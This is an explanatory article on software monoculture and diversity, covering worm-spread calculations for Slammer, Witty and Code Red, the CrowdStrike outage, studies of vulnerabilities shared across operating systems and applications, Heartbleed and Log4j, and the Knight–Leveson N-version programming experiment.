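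The formula soon stops working for a worm this fast. If each infected machine had kept sending 4,000 probes a second, Slammer would have infected 90 per cent of its victims in a little over three minutes. It took up to ten minutes because its traffic filled the network. At the peak, infected machines together sent about 55 million probes a second, only some 730 each. Many sites blocked the traffic within an hour, but by then nearly all the vulnerable machines were infected.

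Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software and a desktop edition of it, not in Windows itself. It infected machines at only about one in 57,000 internet addresses, yet it was the fastest worm recorded up to then.

The Witty worm of March 2004 attacked an even smaller population, about 12,000 machines running firewall and other security products from Internet Security Systems. Shannon and Moore found that an infected machine sent 357 probes a second on average, and 970 at the peak of the outbreak. The formula gives a doubling time of about 12 minutes at the lower rate and just over 4 minutes at the higher one.

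Witty also had a head start. It infected 110 machines in its first ten seconds, far too many for random probing, so its author must have used a list of targets or machines hijacked earlier. Starting from the 160 machines infected after 30 seconds, the formula puts Witty at 90 per cent of its victims after about 40 minutes, if each machine sent 970 probes a second throughout. Shannon and Moore's measurements show it levelling off after about 45. (Their article misprints the number of internet addresses as 4.3 million, but the calculation requires 4.3 billion.)

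The count of 12,000 is less certain than the speed. Shannon and Moore called it a maximum, but in *Witty once more*, a post from the security company F-Secure, Mikko (2004) thought it was probably too low. Witty overwrote parts of its victims' disks, so some machines may have crashed before anyone outside could detect them. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) found that about 10 per cent of the vulnerable machines escaped because of a mistake in how the worm generated random addresses.

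Witty's victims had all installed security software, so they had taken more care over security than most people. The worm appeared the day after the flaw it exploited and its patch became public. Shannon and Moore concluded that running an uncommon program no longer offered much protection from worms.

Weaver told eWeek that Witty could have spread as fast as Slammer if it had attacked a more widespread product. That product would have needed about 300,000 users by the formula, because Witty's victims sent fewer probes than Slammer's even at the peak.

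The next table shows how population size affects a worm with Slammer's early speed, assuming the worm starts from one machine and its traffic does not clog the network.

| Vulnerable machines | Doubling time | Time to infect 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 10 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 37,500 | 20 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 20,000 | 37 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 7,500 | 99 seconds | 27 minutes |
| 750 | 17 minutes | 3.5 hours |

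Moore and colleagues reached a similar conclusion more cautiously, writing that a worm like Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour. Reducing the vulnerable population a hundredfold would cut the number of infected machines from 75,000 to 750 and give administrators more time, but they would still have only a few hours to notice the worm and respond.

An attacker who already has a list of vulnerable machines does not need to search for them, so being rare does little to protect those machines. Staniford and colleagues described this technique in 2002 and calculated that a worm with a complete list could infect its whole target population in tens of seconds.

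### When a smaller population stops a worm

All these calculations assume that an infected machine stays infected. If owners instead patch it or disconnect it after an average of *D* seconds, it has time to infect about *rVD*/*A* others while the worm is still rare. If that number is above 1, the outbreak grows. If it is below 1, each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. The critical population is

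*V* = *A*/(*rD*).

People who say that enough diversity would stop a worm have this threshold in mind. The diversity needed depends on how fast the worm probes for targets and how fast people clean up infected machines.

Each machine infected with Code Red initially infected 1.8 others an hour. If owners had removed infected machines after two hours on average, each would have infected about 3.6 others. Dividing the same machines equally among four systems, only one of them vulnerable, would have reduced that to 0.9 and stopped the worm. Two systems would not have been enough. But two hours is very optimistic, since owners took 11 days to fix somewhat more than half of the vulnerable machines. With an average of one day, each infected machine would have infected about 43 others, and stopping the worm would have required at least 44 equally common systems.

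Slammer was much harder to stop. Even if owners had removed every infected machine after an hour, the critical population would have been about 300. To stop it in a population of 75,000, they would have needed to remove each infected machine within about 14 seconds. Witty removed its own victims by damaging their disks, and half of them were inactive after 12 hours, but this was far too late to affect the spread.

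The threshold of 43 per cent of machines that Geer cited in 2005 therefore cannot be a general rule for scanning worms. With an average removal time of one hour, Code Red would have needed at least 56 per cent of its original population to keep growing, while Slammer would have needed less than 0.5 per cent of its own.

### Dividing the risk among several systems

Even when diversity does not stop an attack, it can limit the damage. Suppose each operating system has a 10 per cent chance each year of a flaw that makes every machine running it fail. A country can put all its machines on one system or divide them equally among *k* systems whose flaws occur independently.

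The expected loss is the same either way. Each system has a 10 per cent chance of failing and takes 1/*k* of the machines with it, so the country loses 10 per cent of its machines a year on average. But the losses come in different sizes:

| Number of systems | Chance of losing everything | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of some loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 19% |
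| 4 | 0.01% | 5.2% | 34% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.16% | 65% |

With four systems, the chance of total loss is 0.1^4, or 0.01 per cent, and the chance of some loss is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34 per cent. With two systems, the failure of either one takes out half the machines, which nearly doubles the chance of losing at least half of them compared with a single system.

So diversity is worthwhile here only if losing everything is much worse than losing a part. That is probably true of a country's hospitals, since working hospitals can take patients from the others. Diversity is harmful if the parts all depend on one another. A factory that runs the four stages of its production line on four different systems stops whenever any of them fails, which raises its yearly risk of stopping from 10 to 34 per cent.

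The benefit also depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that a flaw common to all four systems causes part of each system's 10 per cent risk, perhaps because they contain the same component. The expected loss is still 10 per cent, but the chance of total loss rises quickly:

| Part of each system's risk that is common to all four | Chance of losing everything | Chance of some loss |
|---|---|---|
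| None | 0.01% | 34% |
| One tenth | 1% | 32% |
| Half | 5% | 24% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If a tenth of the risk is common, total loss becomes about a hundred times as likely as it would be under independence. Adding more systems hardly helps, because the common flaw brings them all down. Insurers have the same problem when many customers rely on one cloud provider. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) describes how an outage at that provider threatens the viability of insurance against cloud interruptions, because insurers usually assume that customers suffer losses independently.

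### Geer's estimate for one company

Correlation also undermines Geer's 2005 calculation. He estimated that a company with 5,000 computers has an even chance of an infection when each computer's risk is 1 in 7,200. He then applied this to employees who each visit one website at random. If about 3,400 of the 25 million websites then in existence were infected, the company would have an even chance of an infection. For a company with 100,000 computers, about 175 infected sites would be enough.

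Schneier's blog post *Monocultures and Operating Systems* (2005) linked to the article, in which the post's readers found several problems. One noticed that an arithmetical error had turned 1.5 per cent of the world's PCs into 15 per cent. Another suggested that the printer had lost a decimal point, but this doesn't explain why Geer went on to discuss the result as 15 per cent and said it felt high.

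A reader called Joe A objected more fundamentally that Geer's formula multiplies the computers' chances of escaping infection, which is valid only if infections are independent. But computers in a monoculture tend to be vulnerable to the same things at the same time.

Suppose an attack that works on the company's standard setup has a 1 in 72 chance of occurring, and that it then infects each computer with a probability of 1 in 100. Each computer's overall risk is still 1 in 7,200, but the chance that the company has any infection at all is at most 1 in 72, or 1.4 per cent, instead of 50 per cent. When an attack occurs, it infects about 50 computers directly. Geer's formula therefore overstates how often a uniform company gets infected, and it leaves out how many machines are infected at once, which was the basis of his case against monoculture.

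Another reader, Filias Cupio, proposed a different remedy based on Geer's assumption of a "soft chewy" interior, in which one infection spreads to the whole company. To keep an outbreak below 100 machines out of 1,000, a company could support ten operating systems, or it could keep one and put firewalls between ten parts of its network. Firewalls are surely easier, but they do not help against an attack that reaches every part of the network separately, for example through a software update.

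### The CrowdStrike failure

A faulty update, not a worm or an attacker, caused the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors a computer for signs of intrusion. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later.

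CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in how Falcon handled one type of detection rule. The rules had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every rule accepted any value in the last field, so the software never looked for the missing one. The test rules did the same, so testing did not reveal the mistake. One of the new rules on 19 July required a particular value in that field, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read a 21st value that did not exist.

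Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The consequences were out of proportion to that share because CrowdStrike's customers ran so many critical services. They included 298 of the 500 largest American companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 5,000 flights and put its costs at $500 million. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that a study in *JAMA Network Open* found disruption to digital services at at least 759 American hospitals. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* notes that Microsoft's Azure cloud had a separate disruption on 18 July, so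 not every problem that week was CrowdStrike's fault.

The worm formula does not apply to the CrowdStrike failure, because no machine infected another. CrowdStrike itself delivered the fault to its customers, so firewalls between computers could not stop it. The failure shows that market share is a poor measure of the danger, because a product on a small minority of machines can be on the ones that matter most.

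The outage is only weak evidence for using several operating systems. Mac and Linux computers kept working only because the faulty file was for Windows. A faulty Linux file might have crashed the Linux machines instead. Over many such accidents, a company with a mix of systems would have smaller failures but more of them, as in the portfolio calculation.

Releasing the update in stages would also have been a cheaper remedy. CrowdStrike sent it to everyone at once, but now releases such updates to a small group of machines first. If the first stage had covered 1 per cent of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed, provided that the company noticed the fault before going further. Customers could already keep the main Falcon software one or two releases behind, but that setting did not cover this kind of update. CrowdStrike now lets them choose when and where to install these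 too. The disadvantage is that the updates are meant to counter new attacks quickly, and a computer that waits goes without that protection for longer.

American officials mostly looked for remedies in better management. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, attributed the outage to human error. GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) emphasises supply chains, testing, contingency plans and information sharing, and does not recommend using a greater variety of products. It compares the outage with the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders entered several federal networks through widely used management software. Members of Congress questioned CrowdStrike about its testing and the way it released updates, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024). In Germany,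 the federal information security office found that 10 per cent of affected organisations were dropping their security supplier's products, but an organisation that puts another company's product on every machine is no more diverse than before.

*How to build a sovereign network?* (2025) blames the CrowdStrike outage on dependence on the combination of CrowdStrike and Windows, and proposes a way to measure how much a network depends on each manufacturer. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) uses the same outage to argue for formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. It also describes a smaller global outage at Google about a year later that had a similar cause. The two remedies are compatible. Verification would make such faults rarer, and less dependence on one manufacturer would limit the damage from those that remain.

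Large outages continued in 2026. Microsoft declared a "Code Red" in November to overhaul how it prevents and handles major failures after one of its services was down for 24 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026). Goldstein (2026) stressed in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that the recent outages were not attacks. When a central service fails, its customers lose it at the same time, even if their own computers have no software in common.

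## Whether different products have different flaws

Dividing a country's computers among several operating systems prevents a total loss only if the systems do not all have the same flaws. Products with different names have nominal diversity, but one exploit may still work on all of them unless they also have effective diversity, meaning that their flaws differ.

Two groups of researchers have measured effective diversity by counting known vulnerabilities that affect more than one product. Both used NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Each entry describes a vulnerability and lists the products it affects.

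### Operating systems

*OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011) studied 11 server operating systems from four families (BSD, Solaris, Linux and Windows). Excluding vague or disputed entries, it counted 1,887 flaws published between 1994 and September 2010. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) extended the count to the end of 2011, for a total of 2,270 flaws.

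They counted the flaws shared by each of the 55 pairs in three ways. The first count covered all the software that came with the operating systems. The second left out applications that a server does not need for basic operation, such as music players and text editors. The third also left out flaws that an attacker cannot exploit over a network. In the 2011 paper, the two exclusions together reduced the number of shared flaws by 56 per cent on average.

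Most of the flaws shared by some very different systems were in applications. In the later count, Solaris and Windows 2000 shared ten flaws, only three of them outside applications.

The table below gives some of the later results. Each percentage is calculated from the paper's counts, and is the number of flaws found in both systems as a share of all the flaws in the system with fewer.

| Pair | Common flaws, no filter | Common flaws, both filters |
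|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 282 (84%) | 40 (71%) |
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 265 (54%) | 85 (62%) |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 66 (31%) | 13 (46%) |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 57 (37%) | 33 (53%) |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 17 (4%) | 6 (9%) |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 2 (1%) | 2 (3%) |
| Debian and Windows 2008 | 0 | 0 |

Systems from the same family shared far more flaws than systems from different families. For example, 84 per cent of the flaws in Windows 2008 were also in Windows 2003.

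The filters reduced the number of shared flaws, but in five of these seven pairs they increased the percentage of flaws that were shared. OpenBSD and FreeBSD went from 57 shared flaws to 33, but those 33 were more than half of OpenBSD's remaining flaws. So an administrator who removes unneeded applications leaves attackers fewer shared flaws to exploit, but any flaw that remains in one system is more likely to be in the other.

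Very few flaws affected many systems. With both filters, 130 flaws were in exactly two systems, 43 were in three, and 7 were in four or more. In the paper's table, the number of pairs with no common flaws doubled from 9 to 18, though the figures in its text are 11 and 21.

Garcia and colleagues also tested whether past overlap predicts future overlap. They imagined a service that runs on four servers and typically keeps working if an attacker controls one, but not two. They chose operating systems for it using the flaws published up to 2005, then counted the flaws published from 2006 to 2010. Four copies of Debian would have had nine flaws, each present on all four servers. A mix of Debian, OpenBSD, Solaris and Windows 2003 would have had only one flaw common to any two servers.

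For organisations with tight budgets, they suggested a mix of two Linux and two BSD systems that the same staff could manage. By their own counts, eight flaws would each have affected two of the four servers, and seven of those were shared by the BSD pair. An attacker needs to capture only two servers to defeat the design, so this mix was hardly better than four copies of Debian.

Another easy option is to mix old and new releases of the same system. In the later paper, Garcia and colleagues compared 17 releases of Debian and Red Hat and found no common flaws in 85 per cent of the pairs. But they acknowledge that the database sometimes omits obsolete releases that are vulnerable, so some of these pairs may share flaws that it doesn't record.

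### Applications that do the same job

Han, Gao and Deng, in *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, examined vulnerabilities published in 2007, including 2,627 entries for application software. All but 25 of the 1,825 vulnerable applications had a substitute that did the same job.

Of those entries, 590 described flaws found in more than one product. Some flaws had several entries, so Han and colleagues used a program to find descriptions with similar wording and then checked the matches by hand. This left 410 distinct flaws. Only 29 of them affected products that were substitutes for each other, about 1 per cent of the application flaws published that year.

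When substitutes shared a flaw, attackers could often reuse an exploit. Han and colleagues found exploits for 20 of the 29 flaws, and for 14 of those the same code worked against the different products. Some of these exploits only made a program crash or hang and did not give the attacker control.

Running one application on two operating systems did much less to remove common flaws. In a random sample of 300 flaws that each affected a single product, 137 were in products that officially ran on several operating systems. Of those, 116 (85 per cent) were present on more than one system. An exploit written for one system may still fail on another, because the memory layout and the commands for controlling the operating system differ. But these differences do not protect against mistakes in a program's design. The game Dropteam, for example, sent players' passwords over the network unencrypted,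 whichever operating system they used.

### What the databases miss

People who report flaws do not always test every product, so they may list a product that does not have the flaw or leave out one that does. Garcia and colleagues therefore could not tell whether their counts were too high or too low. Less popular products also get less scrutiny. OpenSolaris had no flaws in common with any release of Windows, but it had only 31 recorded flaws.

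Garcia and colleagues' Linux counts are probably much too low. Ubuntu is built from Debian, yet they found that only 15 of its 90 recorded flaws were also in Debian. They attributed this to each Linux distribution customising its kernel and system software. But Han and colleagues found that 71 of 111 Linux operating system flaws in 2007 affected several distributions, which they attributed to the shared kernel. Garcia and colleagues' figures for the same year allow at most 11 flaws that affected more than one of Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat. The most likely explanation is that Garcia and colleagues searched for the names of operating systems and so missed flaws listed only under the name of the kernel, a limitation they mention themselves.

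Their method also tends to miss mistakes that different programmers repeat. They counted a flaw as shared only if a single entry listed both systems, but a repeated mistake often has a separate entry for each product. The 29 flaws that Han and colleagues found in substitutes had 69 entries in total.

On the other hand, the counts may exaggerate the danger, because an attacker may need a different exploit for each system even when the flaw is the same. Researchers cannot check this with the vulnerability database because it does not include exploits. Garcia and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of ordinary bugs in four database products, where the bug reports usually included a script that reproduced the failure. The researchers could therefore check which products each bug affected. Few bugs affected more than one product, and none made more than two fail.

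These counts end in 2011, and several of the operating systems are now obsolete, so the exact percentages may not apply to current products. The contrast between related and unrelated systems is more likely to have lasted, because related systems still reuse code.

Flaws shared by several products are not rare in general. Garcia and colleagues cite Rajnovic's analysis of 2,356 vulnerabilities published between 2000 and 2010, which found that 21 per cent affected more than one vendor. This is close to the 22 per cent of application entries that affected several products in 2007. Most of those products were not substitutes for one another, but an organisation might well use several of them for different jobs, and one flaw would then expose them all.

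### How different products get the same flaw

Many products share a flaw because they contain the same library, which is ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs. OpenSSL, a free library for encrypting internet traffic, had a flaw called Heartbleed that became public in April 2014. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message and ask for it back, to check that the connection still worked. It did not check that the message was as long as the sender claimed, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was stored next to the message in the other computer's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys.

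Apache and nginx were competing web servers, but both commonly used OpenSSL. A company that ran half its websites on each could have had the Heartbleed flaw on all of them. Microsoft's web server used Microsoft's own encryption library and did not have the flaw. OpenSSL was a monoculture that most users had never heard of, and Geer commented at the time that only monocultures make internet-wide failures possible.

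An even more dangerous flaw became public in December 2021 in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record their activity. If an attacker got a program to record a specially written line of text, Log4j could fetch code from the attacker's computer and run it. Products from many companies contained the library, and their customers often did not know this.

A common standard can also give products the same flaw. In the later count by Garcia and colleagues, the most widespread flaw was in how six of the 11 operating systems handled TCP. It let attackers disrupt a machine by manipulating its records of open connections. (The 2011 paper gives the number of systems as nine, which contradicts its own table of pairs.) The standard may not be the only cause, though, because operating systems often reuse each other's TCP code.

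Cryptography provides a clearer example. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed two days earlier that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use.

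If an algorithm has a mathematical weakness, every program that implements it correctly has that weakness, even if separate teams wrote the programs without sharing code.

Programmers can also make the same mistake independently, often because they find the same parts of a task difficult. MagicISO and UltraISO, two programs for working with disc images, both had a buffer overflow that an attacker could trigger with an overlong filename in the same type of file. Three small web servers crashed or hung when they received many requests for nonexistent pages. Han and colleagues do not say whether any of these products shared code, so some of the mistakes may have been copied.

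### Whether interoperability requires uniformity

Microsoft's encryption library could communicate with OpenSSL without having Heartbleed, which supports Geer's distinction between a protocol and the programs that implement it. The weaknesses announced in December 2026 are harder to avoid by using a different implementation, because two computers cannot exchange encrypted messages unless both support the same algorithm. Interoperability therefore requires some uniformity, though much less than exists in practice.

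A standard can reduce even this uniformity by offering several algorithms. Two computers then need only one in common, and can switch to another if somebody breaks it. They can also combine two algorithms based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. But each extra algorithm needs more code, which may have its own faults, and an attacker may be able to trick the computers into choosing the weakest algorithm they both accept.

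The response to the December discovery was to move everyone to the same new algorithms faster. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster move to NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI said these standards rely on different mathematics and do not have the newly discovered weaknesses.

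However, two of the main new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on the mathematics of lattices, so a single advance could weaken both. In the same week, Anthropic published research on lattices that was unrelated to the weaknesses announced on 5 December. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic had not found a practical way to break either standard, but said the work left it "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run.

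According to Otto, the US National Security Agency stressed that being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as its strength. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) likewise advises organisations to keep up with cryptography that is developing faster than they are used to. Easy replacement, like a patch, shortens the period during which everyone has the same flaw. It does not make the internet more diverse, since everyone may still use the same algorithm at any given time. It also does not help with equipment that nobody can update, which the agency told organisations to identify and prioritise.

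## N-version programming and the Knight–Leveson experiment

When two competing products have the same flaw, it is often hard to tell whether their programmers made the same mistake or copied the same code. Researchers can rule out copying in an experiment where people who have no contact with one another write the same program from scratch. Computer scientists ran several such experiments from the late 1970s onwards because they hoped to build very reliable systems out of separately written programs.

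### Three programs and a vote

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming, the best-known form of design diversity, in 1978. *N* is the number of versions of the program that vote on each result. The idea came from hardware, where engineers already ran several identical components and compared their results.

Suppose that each of three versions fails on a fraction *p* of inputs. Suppose also that they have failure independence, meaning that one version's failure on an input makes another's failure on it no more likely. The vote can go wrong only when at least two versions fail. Exactly two fail with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), because there are three possible pairs, and all three fail with probability *p*³. The system therefore fails with probability

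3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three versions fail independently, each on 1 input in 100, a system that takes their majority vote fails on about 1 in 3,400, or about 34 times less often than a single version. The improvement is roughly 1/(3*p), where p is the failure rate of each version, so making the versions ten times as reliable also makes the improvement from voting ten times as large. But if all three versions always fail on the same inputs, voting doesn't reduce failures at all.

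Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes some of the proposals that supporters based on this arithmetic. They hoped that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and that two versions could be tested by comparing their outputs on large numbers of inputs, without anyone working out the right answers. One proposal was even to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

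Engineers were already using separately written programs where lives depended on them. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, movable surfaces on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a delay, and the crew could still land safely with backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Two programs that disagree cannot produce a majority, so both systems went into a safe state instead. Neither system could detect a mistake that both of its programs made in the same way.

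Knight and Leveson cite a report that about half of the European systems with redundant software had turned out to contain shared faults. But before their experiment, nobody had designed one to test whether versions fail independently.

### The 1986 experiment

John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, asked students in advanced classes at both universities to write the same program. They obtained 27 versions, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine.

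The task, known as the Launch Interceptor problem, came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points representing radar echoes and checks them against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. An earlier experiment with the same task had revealed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to the students.

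The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with one another. They sent questions by email, and when a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. They had 15 sample inputs with correct results for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. The tests differed for each program because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

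Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program, which had been through several million tests. For each input, a version had to produce 241 yes-or-no results: a 15-by-15 table, a list of 15, and the launch decision. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of the 241 results differed from the reference program's. Most radar scans contain nothing new, so Knight and Leveson estimated that a million of these unusual inputs corresponded to about twenty years of real use.

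The programs were individually good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, slightly more than all the others combined.

But coincident failures, in which two or more versions fail on the same input, occurred on 1,255 inputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. The excess is even larger for inputs on which more than two versions failed. The expected numbers in this table are calculated from the failure rates of the individual versions.

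| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.45 |
| 4 or more | 361 | 0.001 |

On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

To check whether chance could explain the excess, Knight and Leveson calculated how many standard deviations separated the observed number of coincident failures from the expected number. This statistic, *z*, was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

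Some pairs of versions failed on many of the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times in the million tests, and version 20, from California, failed on all of those inputs. Version 20 failed 936 times in total, so if the failures had been independent, the two versions would probably never have failed together. Similar teaching at one university cannot explain the shared faults, because in the preliminary analysis each one involved versions from both universities.

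### How much the vote helped

Voting still made the programs more reliable. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) used the experiment's data to calculate average failure rates of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.000037 for all possible groups of three, a 19-fold improvement. For a *p* of 0.0007, the formula predicts a failure rate of 0.0000015 for groups of three, an improvement of more than 470-fold. The real groups failed about 25 times as often as predicted.

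Even the factor of 19 depends heavily on one bad program. When Littlewood and colleagues left out the worst version, the average failure rate of single versions halved to 0.00035. The rate for triples fell only from 0.000037 to 0.000032, because the other two versions in a triple had usually outvoted the bad one. Without that version, voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of 11.

These are averages, and individual triples varied a great deal. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some triples were considerably less reliable than some single versions. No triple could be more reliable than the six versions that never failed. But a customer who commissions one program does not know whether it will be like those six or like the one that failed 9,656 times, so voting is useful as insurance against a bad program.

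### Identical faults and coincident failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 versions. About half involved two or more programs.

One of the shared faults arose because four of the students compared the cosines of angles, when the specification required programs to compare the angles themselves. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, since different angles between 0 and 180 degrees have different cosines. But the programs compared numbers only to a limited precision, and the cosines of small angles are nearly equal. To four decimal places, for example, the cosines of 1 degree and 1.1 degrees are both 0.9998, so a program working to that precision would treat the angles as equal. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis rather than to the specification.

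The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but Knight and Leveson counted only eight cases in which it made more than one version fail on the same input. Programs can therefore have the same fault and still mostly fail on different inputs.

Another shared fault arose in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. Some students did this by measuring the angle at one of the points, but more than one forgot that the points are in line at 180 degrees as well as at 0. This caused 231 failures in one version and only 37 in another, because the rest of their code differed. Whenever the second version failed, so did the first.

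Different faults can also cause coincident failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently unrelated mistakes made versions among the 27 fail together, because certain special cases were difficult in several parts of the task. *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (Walker and Caglayan, 1991) reports that unrelated errors could also cause coincident failures in another set of twenty programs.

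Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives the example of a program that has to detect and ignore faulty sensors. One version might ignore too many sensors and another too few. These are different mistakes, but both tend to produce wrong results when a sensor breaks.

A voting system compares outputs, so its reliability depends on coincident failures. Counting how many faults look alike is not enough to estimate it.

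### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Knight and Leveson concluded that the versions did not fail independently on this problem. They did not know whether the result extended to other programs, and called for more experiments. They wrote that the result "does not mean that N-version programming does not work". It meant that an N-version system might be less reliable than predicted by assuming independence, and they suggested that using more versions might make up the difference.

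A preprint of the paper went further and advised engineers to defer using the method in crucial systems until there was more evidence. The journal version, which Knight and Leveson quote at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), limits this advice to systems whose reliability analysis had assumed that failures were independent.

Independence was an appealing assumption because manufacturers of safety-critical systems need to justify extremely low failure rates. American aviation rules are usually taken to allow no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. According to Littlewood and colleagues, showing with 99 per cent confidence that a system averages 10,000 hours between failures takes about 46,000 hours of failure-free testing. By the same calculation, showing an average of a billion hours would take 4.6 billion hours of testing, or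 more than 500,000 years. A manufacturer who could assume that versions fail independently would only have to test each one to a modest standard and multiply their failure probabilities. After the experiment, manufacturers needed evidence of independence to justify doing this.

### The dispute with Avižienis and his students

Avižienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the result. Avižienis wrote that it measured only a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied publicly in 1990, after what they described as nearly five years of misrepresentation.

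The critics' first objection was that the experiment had not tested N-version programming, because it lacked the strict rules for development and communication that UCLA now used. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the published definition, which was to write the versions independently, and had isolated their programmers in the same way as UCLA. They also noted that students had written the programs in UCLA's experiments. One of Knight and Leveson's participants had more than ten years of professional experience, but his or her program failed on the same inputs as one written by a student with no professional experience.

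Avižienis and Lyu also objected that the task was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was 6 pages long, compared with 64 for a flight-control experiment at UCLA. Knight and Leveson replied that theirs was short because they had left out everything about how to solve the problem. UCLA's specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ. This is a strong reply to the objection about diversity, but it doesn't show that the result would hold for a program of a million lines. Knight and Leveson had acknowledged in 1986 that their result applied only to small parts of large systems.

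The critics considered 200 acceptance tests far too few. Joseph called this and the random choice of inputs for the main trial "completely unacceptable" for systems on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson explained that the students had already tested their programs, and that the 200 tests only checked whether a program was good enough to include. They said the million inputs simulated the program's working life and were not meant as testing. They agreed that their procedures would be insufficient for life-critical software.

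The evidence is mixed on whether more testing would have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson cited a study of eight versions by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. A plausible reason is that test designers overlook the same cases as programmers. But *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that, in an experiment with twenty programs, most of the shared faults were trivial and proper testing easily detected them. Only two of the seven shared faults were difficult, and ambiguities in the specification had caused both.

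Joseph also disputed the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its versions failed. Joseph thought it failed only if those versions produced similar wrong answers, since otherwise the system could detect the error. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has also failed, and that a program that stopped every time it ran would count as perfectly reliable by Joseph's standard.

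Each definition makes sense for some systems. The Gothenburg railway could safely turn its signals red, while an aircraft whose pilots need computers to steer cannot stop. In this experiment the choice probably made little difference. Critics had suggested voting on each of the 241 results separately, so that versions with errors in different places could correct one another. When Knight and Leveson's group did this, their findings were identical to those they had published.

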